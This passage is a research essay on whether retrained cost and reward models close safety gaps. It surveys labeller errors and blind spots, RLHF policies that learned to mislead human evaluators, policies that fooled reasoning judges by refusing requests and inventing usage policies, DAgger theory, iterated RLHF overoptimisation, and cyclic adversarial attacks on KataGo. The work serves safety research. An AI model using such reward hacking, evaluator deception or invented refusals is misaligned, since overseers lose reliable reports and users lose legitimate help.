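Suppose a labeller calls an unsafe state safe with probability $m$ and a safe state unsafe with probability $f$. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, the average label is $1-m$ for an unsafe state and $f$ for a safe one. The gap between them is

$$1-m-f$$

If 10% of labels are wrong for both safe and unsafe states, the gap between the two groups' average labels shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but unsafe states still have the higher average. *Checking the Checkers* gives the same factor of 0.8 for a policy that trains directly on a noisy checker's verdicts.

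Random mistakes cause more trouble when there is a cost limit, because meeting the limit depends on the level of the scores as well as the gap between safe and unsafe ones. If mistakes give safe steps an average label of 0.1 and the cost model outputs that average as the cost, a policy that is safe for all 1,000 steps of an episode has a predicted cost of 100. With a limit of 40, no policy could satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier would keep rising. RLSF avoids this by rounding each cost to 0 or 1. But if labellers miss a danger 60% of the time, rounding makes the cost model score it as safe every time.

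Random mistakes also do more damage when unsafe states are rare. If 10 of 1,000 labelled states are unsafe and the labeller is wrong 5% of the time, the labeller will mark about 50 safe states as unsafe, along with nine or ten of the states that really are unsafe. About five in six "unsafe" labels will be wrong.

The Atari experiments fit this pattern. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human labellers got 5–10% of comparisons wrong. When the researchers added errors at such rates to the program's labels, performance fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so few comparisons carry any information, and each wrong one probably matters more.

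In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues built simulated teachers with particular faults, including these three:

- **Careless.** The teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- **Noisy.** The teacher chooses with some randomness, and errs more often when the two clips are of similar quality.
- **Short-sighted.** The teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last.

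The two learning methods in the benchmark often did poorly with the careless and noisy teachers. A standard correction, which trains the reward model to be less certain of each label, helped only slightly. The short-sighted teacher makes systematic mistakes. A safety labeller who made the same kind of mistake might overlook a collision at the start of a clip if the robot drove well afterwards.

Language-model training seems less sensitive to wrong labels. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm. One likely reason is that Plesner and colleagues drew new errors on each pass through the data, so the errors could average out. In a retraining loop, a wrong label stays in the buffer, and the cost model trains on it repeatedly. Asking for the same label several times and taking the majority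 helps if the errors are independent. With a 10% error rate, the majority of five labels is wrong less than 1% of the time.

### Well-meant labels that teach the wrong thing

Asking again doesn't help if the labeller would give the same wrong answer each time. Ibarz and colleagues saw this when they replaced the program that supplied their labels with contractors, who had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Performance was similar in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random mistakes explain part of the drop in Montezuma's Revenge. Much of the rest came from contractors rewarding what looked like good play:

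- **Pong and Breakout.** They cared more about hitting the ball than scoring. The agent could therefore gain by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.
- **Montezuma's Revenge.** They penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They probably meant to encourage exploration, but their preferences led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats the same fruitless behaviour because the reward model gives it a high score.

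These results come from very few runs with human labels, and more human labels improved performance in Pong, so not all of the shortfall there was systematic. The game score is also only one definition of success, and a safety labeller who penalised every death might be doing exactly what the developers want. The contractors who labelled ReQueST's arena clips gave low scores near the edge, before any fall, which probably made the agent safer. Labels that err towards caution lower the agent's reward but don't give the policy something to exploit, as lenient labels do.

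*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that a checker that wrongly accepts answers can do more harm when its error is more consistent. Its language models trained against a checker with errors built in. In one version, the word "python" made the checker accept wrong answers. When this trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

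A labeller who catches a danger half the time may therefore be good enough, as long as the cost model keeps the intermediate score. In the three-region example, a predicted cost of 0.5 for region C would make C less attractive than the safe region A once the multiplier passed 8. The dangers that remain are those the labeller almost always misses.

### Why blind spots take over

Suppose a cost model misses 640 separate dangers, and 5% of them, or 32, also look safe to the labeller. In each round, the labeller finds half of the remaining dangers that they can recognise, and retraining fixes those. If the policy exploits all the remaining dangers equally, the labeller's blind spots make up a growing share of what it exploits:

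| Rounds completed | Dangers the labeller can recognise | Labeller's blind spots | Blind spots as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 608 | 32 | 5% |
| 1 | 304 | 32 | 10% |
| 2 | 152 | 32 | 17% |
| 3 | 76 | 32 | 30% |
| 4 | 38 | 32 | 46% |
| 5 | 19 | 32 | 63% |

Retraining has cut the number of missed dangers by 92%, from 640 to 51, but it can never remove the last 32. After ten rounds, about 33 would remain, but the labeller would find only about one of them and might conclude that the cost model was nearly perfect.

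A policy that always moves to the most rewarding missed danger could get stuck sooner. Each move has about a 5% chance of landing on one of the blind spots. If it does, the labeller marks the danger safe and the predicted cost remains at 0, so the policy stays there. The chance of getting stuck within 14 moves is just over half.

None of the selection rules for labelling solves this problem, because they only choose which examples the labeller sees, and the labeller can still fail to recognise what those examples show. Adversarial search has the same limit if the same labeller checks its results.

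### Mistakes the policy learns to cause

The example keeps the number of blind spots at 32, but training might increase it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a policy's errors harder for people to spot. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a policy trains against a reward model based on people's judgements.

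The study used two tasks. In the first, a language model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

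The question-answering policy was trained against one of two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
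|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. For a cost model, accepting a wrong output corresponds to labelling an unsafe response as safe. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests.

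The trained policies produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained policy's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

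When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

### A dispute over the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the question-answering task, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never received the story, so they couldn't determine whether an answer was right. The policy received only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the main way left to raise its score was to make its arguments more persuasive.

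They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and showed both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy. They found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the forum version, the original researchers argue that cutting long texts is common in training and that real labellers often have no time to check a long source.

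The question-answering figures are therefore a poor guide to how often people are misled after normal training. They may be a better guide to training in which the labeller lacks the information to judge and the policy cannot score well honestly. Constrained training could create similar conditions if a labeller saw only part of what a robot did and the task was hard to complete safely. The programming result is stronger evidence, but the experiment still needs to be repeated with complete problems.

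### AI judges as labellers

Language models can label far more behaviour than people can, but they also miss some kinds of error, as people do. In the Adv-RM experiments, for example, a language-model judge confirmed far fewer of the attacks on one reward model than people did.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a policy trains against a model that learned from an AI labeller. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and the study treated its scores as correct. Smaller judges learned from about 164,000 of these labelled examples, and policies then trained against those judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others had learned from the large model's reasoning and reasoned in writing before scoring.

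Policies trained against judges that didn't reason showed ordinary overoptimisation, with scores from the small judge still rising as scores from the large model began to fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges also got very high scores from the large model, but some did so by deceiving it. These policies refused the request, invented a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The large model's instructions already prohibited this sort of manipulation. The same tactic also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred one such policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

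Liu and colleagues never updated the judges while the policies trained, but their results suggest what relabelling would do. New labels from the large model should help the judges that didn't reason, because the large model gives low scores to the responses that fooled them. For the reasoning judges, the new labels would also give high scores to the responses that exploit them. These judges seem to have copied the large model closely enough to make the same mistakes, so a policy could learn to fool the large model without training against it.

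An unnecessary refusal is unhelpful but usually harmless, so a cost model would be right to score it as safe. The more worrying equivalent would be a harmful response with an invented justification that led both the cost model and its labeller to score it as safe. The experiment doesn't test this.

### Helping the labeller see more

To remove blind spots, developers need to improve the labeller's judgement or add a labeller with different weaknesses. Wen and colleagues say language models could assist people by breaking a task into parts, writing test cases, pointing out flaws, and debating each other. They note that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

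Testing a detector on deliberately planted errors may not show whether it will catch the errors a policy makes on its own. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to write them on purpose, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own policy.

A slower, more careful labeller can also recheck a random sample of the examples the first labeller called safe. If the second labeller finds no dangers in 300 examples, developers can be 95% confident that the same labeller would find dangers in fewer than 1% of all the examples labelled safe. The check is most useful if the second labeller has information the first lacked, such as the full story or the complete recording of a robot's run.

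## Do repeated rounds close the gap, or does the policy keep finding new errors?

In theory, repeated retraining can close the gap. If the learned model trains on pooled data from every round and several other conditions hold, its average error on the states the current policy visits becomes small. Neural-network cost models don't meet all these conditions. In experiments, repeated rounds have made learned models much harder to exploit, but exploitable errors have remained after the last round.

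### What dataset aggregation guarantees

The best-known guarantee comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. If the policy trains only on states that the expert visited, one mistake can take it to an unfamiliar state, where it makes more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes in an episode of $T$ steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

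Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. **Run** the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. **Ask the expert** for the right action in each state.
3. **Pool** the answers with the data from all earlier rounds.
4. **Train** the next policy on the whole pool.

Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states visited over $N$ rounds. If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $T$, at least one policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

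$$\text{error of }\hat\pi\text{ on the states it visits itself}\;\le\;\varepsilon_N+O(1/T)$$

The proof relies on regret, which here is the average error of the successive policies, each measured on its own states, minus $\varepsilon_N$. Training on the pooled data shrinks regret towards zero as the rounds continue. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so if the average error is low, that policy's error is low too.

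Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger and one lap of data per round, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

The argument also works for a cost model, with its error measured on the states visited by the policy that trained against it. The regret calculation allows the data to change in any way between rounds, even adversarially. A policy that seeks out the cost model's errors therefore doesn't invalidate the argument by itself, but it makes the other assumptions harder to meet:

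- **Correct labels.** The guarantee measures agreement with the labeller, so it says nothing about the labeller's blind spots.
- **One model that fits all the data.** If the cost model's inputs leave out what makes a state dangerous, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high however many rounds there are.
- **A strongly convex loss.** The loss must curve upwards in every direction as the model changes, so that each batch of labels helps to determine the whole model. The loss of a neural network doesn't have this property.
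- **Many rounds.** For episodes of 1,000 steps, the theorem calls for something like 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Safe RLHF* had three. RLSF, which retrains about every 50,000 steps, comes closer.

The convexity condition matters most when the policy optimises against the model. Labelling one dangerous region may not change the model's score for another, so the policy can move there and the model can be completely wrong again.

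The guarantee also applies to some policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. To find that policy, developers have to test each one on labelled states from its own behaviour.

### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) offers a different theory, about whether retraining ever stops changing a model whose predictions alter what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, and the cycle repeats. Unlike DAgger, this loop trains each model only on the data that resulted from the previous model.

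A model is stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to produces the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round brings the parameters closer to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model:

$$\text{distance after a round}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa\beta}{\gamma}\times\text{distance before it},\qquad \frac{\kappa\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, $\beta$ limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. If the fraction is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original value.

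If the data change too much in response to the model, retraining can go back and forth forever. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Every retrained model is therefore wrong, and the predictions alternate between 1 and 0. A cost model trained only on the latest labels could behave similarly if its predicted cost for a dangerous state fell whenever the policy stopped visiting that state.

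A small change in a cost model can cause a large change in the policy. Suppose the penalty weight is 6 in the three-region example, where region C is unsafe and earns 9, and region A is safe and earns 5. If the predicted cost of C is 0.66, a step there is worth 5.04 after the penalty, and the best policy spends all its time in C. If the predicted cost is 0.67, the step is worth 4.98, and the best policy spends all its time in A. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, make the same point about language models trained with PPO, and conclude that the theorem doesn't guarantee that their loop will settle. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy would make the policy change more gradually.

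*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This describes a neural network more naturally, but the difficulty here remains because a tiny change in a prediction makes the policy jump from C to A.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Stability only means that the model fits the data it produces. A model that wrongly flags the safe region E is stable, because the policy never goes there to collect the labels that would correct it. A model that misses a danger is also stable if the policy settles there and the labeller also misses the danger.

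Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest possible error on the data it gives rise to. They prove that the two are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex. An optimal model could still be useless for safety, because it only has to predict well. In another of their examples, a forecast changes the bias of a coin, and the optimal forecast is more extreme than the stable one because a more extreme forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. Similarly, a cost model that flagged everything except A would drive the policy into A, the one region where the model's predictions were sure to be right.

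### Four missed regions

The three-region example can show what a developer would see from one round to the next. Suppose the cost model now misses four unsafe regions: C, which earns 9, D, which earns 8, and two new ones, F and G, which earn 7 and 6. Safe behaviour in A still earns 5. Each round provides only enough labels to correct the cost model in the region the policy is exploiting.

| Round | Policy's region | Reward | Advantage over safe behaviour | Predicted cost | True cost |
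|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | D | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | F | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | G | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of exploiting an error shrinks steadily, but the true cost doesn't change until the last error is gone. The policy is exactly as unsafe in round 4 as in round 1, and violations don't improve until round 5, even though the reward shows gradual progress throughout.

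This example is consistent with the DAgger guarantee. The model's average error is 100% over the first four rounds, 10% over 40 and 1% over 400, because the same four failures make up a smaller and smaller share of the rounds. The guarantee is useful only once there have been many more rounds than separate dangers the model has missed.

More frequent retraining shortens the policy's visit to each dangerous region, but doesn't reduce the number of regions it visits. If the policy spends each 50,000-step round entirely in a region the cost model missed, the four regions add up to 200,000 unsafe steps. With 5,000-step rounds, the total is 20,000, provided that each round still has enough labels to correct the model.

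The shrinking advantage can also end the sequence early. Suppose training penalizes moving away from the starting policy, and the penalty is 1.5 points per step larger for reaching a missed region than for reaching A. G is then not worth exploiting, so the policy settles in A in round 4. However, the error in G remains, and the policy could exploit it if the developers later weakened the penalty.

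Two other changes to the example make a large difference:

- **Repairs that generalise.** If C, D and F look alike to the model, labels from C may teach it to flag all three. The policy then goes from C to G to A, and only two rounds are unsafe.
- **Repairs that create new errors.** Retraining may cause the model to miss dangers that it used to flag. If each repair opens an average of $r$ new errors that the policy can profit from, and $r$ is less than 1, the expected number of repairs is $4/(1-r)$. This gives 8 repairs if $r$ is 0.5 and 40 if it is 0.9. If $r$ is above 1, the sequence may never end.

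Redwood's injury classifier provides some indirect evidence that $r$ can be low, because retraining didn't seem to create many new errors. But people searched for those errors, and a policy might find different ones.

### Four rounds with a learned reward model

Wolf and colleagues measured overoptimisation over several complete rounds. They trained a language model policy with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement.

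In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. A new reward model learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps. The researchers ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for every version of the method except one, which used four. They measured the results on 2,000 instructions held out from training.

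They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is a response from the trained policy $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the trained policy produces more responses that the starting policy would rarely produce. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so a divergence of 200 nats means that the trained policy typically gives each token of its responses at least 2.2 times the probability that the starting policy gives it.

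In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. The policy could move this far because the penalty for doing so was very weak, subtracting only 0.02 from the reward at 200 nats. A stronger penalty might prevent such a collapse, but it would also limit how much the policy could improve.

The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

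| What carries over | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them was best |
| Reward models | The latest model, the average or lowest score from all rounds' models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small models |
| Starting policy | The original, the previous round's, or a blend | The original was most reliable |

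In the label comparison, every round restarted from the original policy. Pooling all the labels gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pool contained 4,000 labelled response pairs, so its advantage could come from having more data as well as from keeping old data. With the total number of labels held constant, a sample from all four rounds was only slightly better than the latest labels alone.

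In the version that used only the latest labels, the fourth reward model trained on no more labels than the first, and the policy started from the same point, yet the gold score stayed positive even at high KL. The main difference was that the labels now covered responses from a trained policy. This is fairly direct evidence that labels on the current policy's behaviour help, although it comes from the version with only four seeds.

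Combining reward models from different rounds made little difference with the 70-million-parameter models. With the larger models, using the average or lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the labels. Every reward model has to score each response during policy training, so these combinations need more compute with each round.

Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after four. The average scores of the reward model and the gold model grew closer. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of scores, since averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, and found that the two models still disagreed more as the policy moved further from its starting point.

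### Policies that don't recover

The starting policy mattered as much as the labels. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, overoptimisation returned in the second round, and the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. A version that sampled labels the same way but restarted from the original policy each time improved in every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute part of this failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. After long training, the policy seldom produces the better responses that an improved reward model would score highly, so repairing the reward model doesn't by itself undo what the policy has learned.

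They also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and trained policies. Average results improved steadily, particularly with the larger reward model, but runs that had become badly overoptimised did not recover.

*Safe RLHF* continued from the previous policy in each round without any such failure, possibly because it used a version of the policy from before overoptimisation set in. Starting again from the original policy is safer if developers can't identify that point reliably, but each round must then repeat the useful progress of earlier rounds.

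All of this evidence comes from small reward models with an error-free labeller. Pooling labels and starting from a clean policy should also help with cost models, because neither benefit depends on whether the learned score measures quality or danger. The smooth improvement may not carry over, because the gold score measures average quality and so rises when the policy's remaining exploits do less harm to quality. With a cost model, the exploits can become less rewarding without becoming less dangerous, as in the four-region example.

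### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The board game Go provides a longer test with a much more capable system. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human, but in 2023 researchers found that a weak opponent could beat it with a strategy called a cyclic attack. KataGo's stones end up in a ring around a small enemy group, and the opponent captures the ring because KataGo doesn't respond to the danger in time. The attack beat a 2022 version in 97% of games, though amateur players can easily learn to defend against it.

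Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness by repeated adversarial training. They alternated two phases for nine rounds:

1. **Defence.** KataGo, the victim, played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Training stopped when its win rate levelled off.
2. **Attack.** The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the improved victim until it won most games or reached a limit on compute.

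With moderate search before each move, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It also beat all the earlier adversaries. But further training usually produced an adversary that could beat the new victim. *SEAS* showed the same pattern in language models.

Tseng and colleagues also tested two other defences. KataGo's developer had added hand-made cyclic positions to its normal training, and the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often adversaries beat each victim. "Visits" measures how much the victim searches before each move, and about 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

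| Victim | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Final adversary from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Victim after nine rounds | New adversary, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Victim after nine rounds | New adversary, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
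| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

Nine rounds partly protected the victim. The separately trained adversary won most games when the victim searched little, but hardly any when the victim searched more. The final adversary in the series still won 42% of games at the victim's highest level of search, although its training took 26% as much compute as the victim's.

The successful attacks against the nine-round victim were all versions of the cyclic attack, differing in details such as the size of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it. These details hardly matter to a human player, but the victim apparently had to learn them one at a time. In terms of the four-region example, its repairs generalised poorly. KataGo's training on hand-made positions also failed to prevent a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. That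 attack won 91% of games against a version from December 2023 at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much compute to find new attacks as to train the victim to resist them. They suggest that a faster way to generate varied attacks might eventually give the victim enough examples to learn a general defence. Nine rounds didn't provide enough variety, even in a game with fixed rules and an unambiguous winner.

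### Do more rounds and larger models favour the defender?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied the same contest with text classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as detecting spam and judging which of two responses is less harmful. In most of the tests, the attacker added ten tokens to the end of a text, using the classifier's gradients to find the tokens most likely to change its classification.

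Each round of adversarial training added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool. The classifier then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attacker's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for classifiers of every size, and accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

These rates apply to an attacker with a fixed compute budget. Attackers with more compute succeeded more often, even against the retrained classifiers. Howe and colleagues measured how much more compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender used more for training. For every size of classifier, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute.

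Larger classifiers shifted this balance towards the defender. They needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained classifier could eventually take more compute than defending it. None of the classifiers they tested had reached that point.

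Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, one classifier was easier to attack than another more than 50 times smaller. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks on language models by the compute they need, also finds that larger models aren't always harder to attack and that the benefit of size depends on the kind of attack.

Howe and colleagues also tested whether the defence transferred to attacks that the classifiers hadn't trained on. Training against the gradient-based attack protected classifiers of all sizes against a weaker method of choosing the extra tokens. When the attacker moved the tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the larger classifiers kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect any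 classifier.

For a cost model, this suggests that repairs may generalise to behaviour that closely resembles the labelled examples, and that larger models may generalise further. It also suggests that a repaired model could still miss the same danger if the policy reaches it in a sufficiently different way.

### A fixed target and a policy that keeps training

In Go and in the classifier experiments, the final attacker faces a frozen target, so it can search until its budget runs out and may need only one remaining weakness to succeed. A policy has the same advantage within a retraining round, because the cost model doesn't change until the next update. But the full retraining loop differs from these experiments in several ways.

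The developers need only one safe policy, whereas a robust Go program has to withstand every opponent. In the four-region example, they could stop after round 5 and deploy the policy that stays in A. Other errors might remain in the cost model, but a deployed policy that has stopped learning won't change to exploit them. A guarantee about a single policy in the sequence, like DAgger's, can therefore be useful.

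Training also puts less pressure on the policy to find errors than on a Go adversary, which benefits from any weakness that leads to a win. The policy benefits only from errors that let it earn more reward.

Finally, updating the cost model with new labels limits how long each exploit lasts, even if it can't prevent the next one. Tseng and colleagues propose a similar defence for Go, in which the victim keeps updating while an adversary tries to learn an exploit, but they didn't test it.

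The retraining loop is harder than the contest in Go in one respect. An attack in Go fails once the victim learns to resist it, but a policy still has to unlearn a dangerous behaviour after the cost model learns to flag it. The policy may not manage this, since some policies in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues couldn't recover.

The loop also loses most of its advantages if developers stop updating the cost model while an old or new policy keeps training against it. The results from Go then become a better guide to the errors the policy might find.
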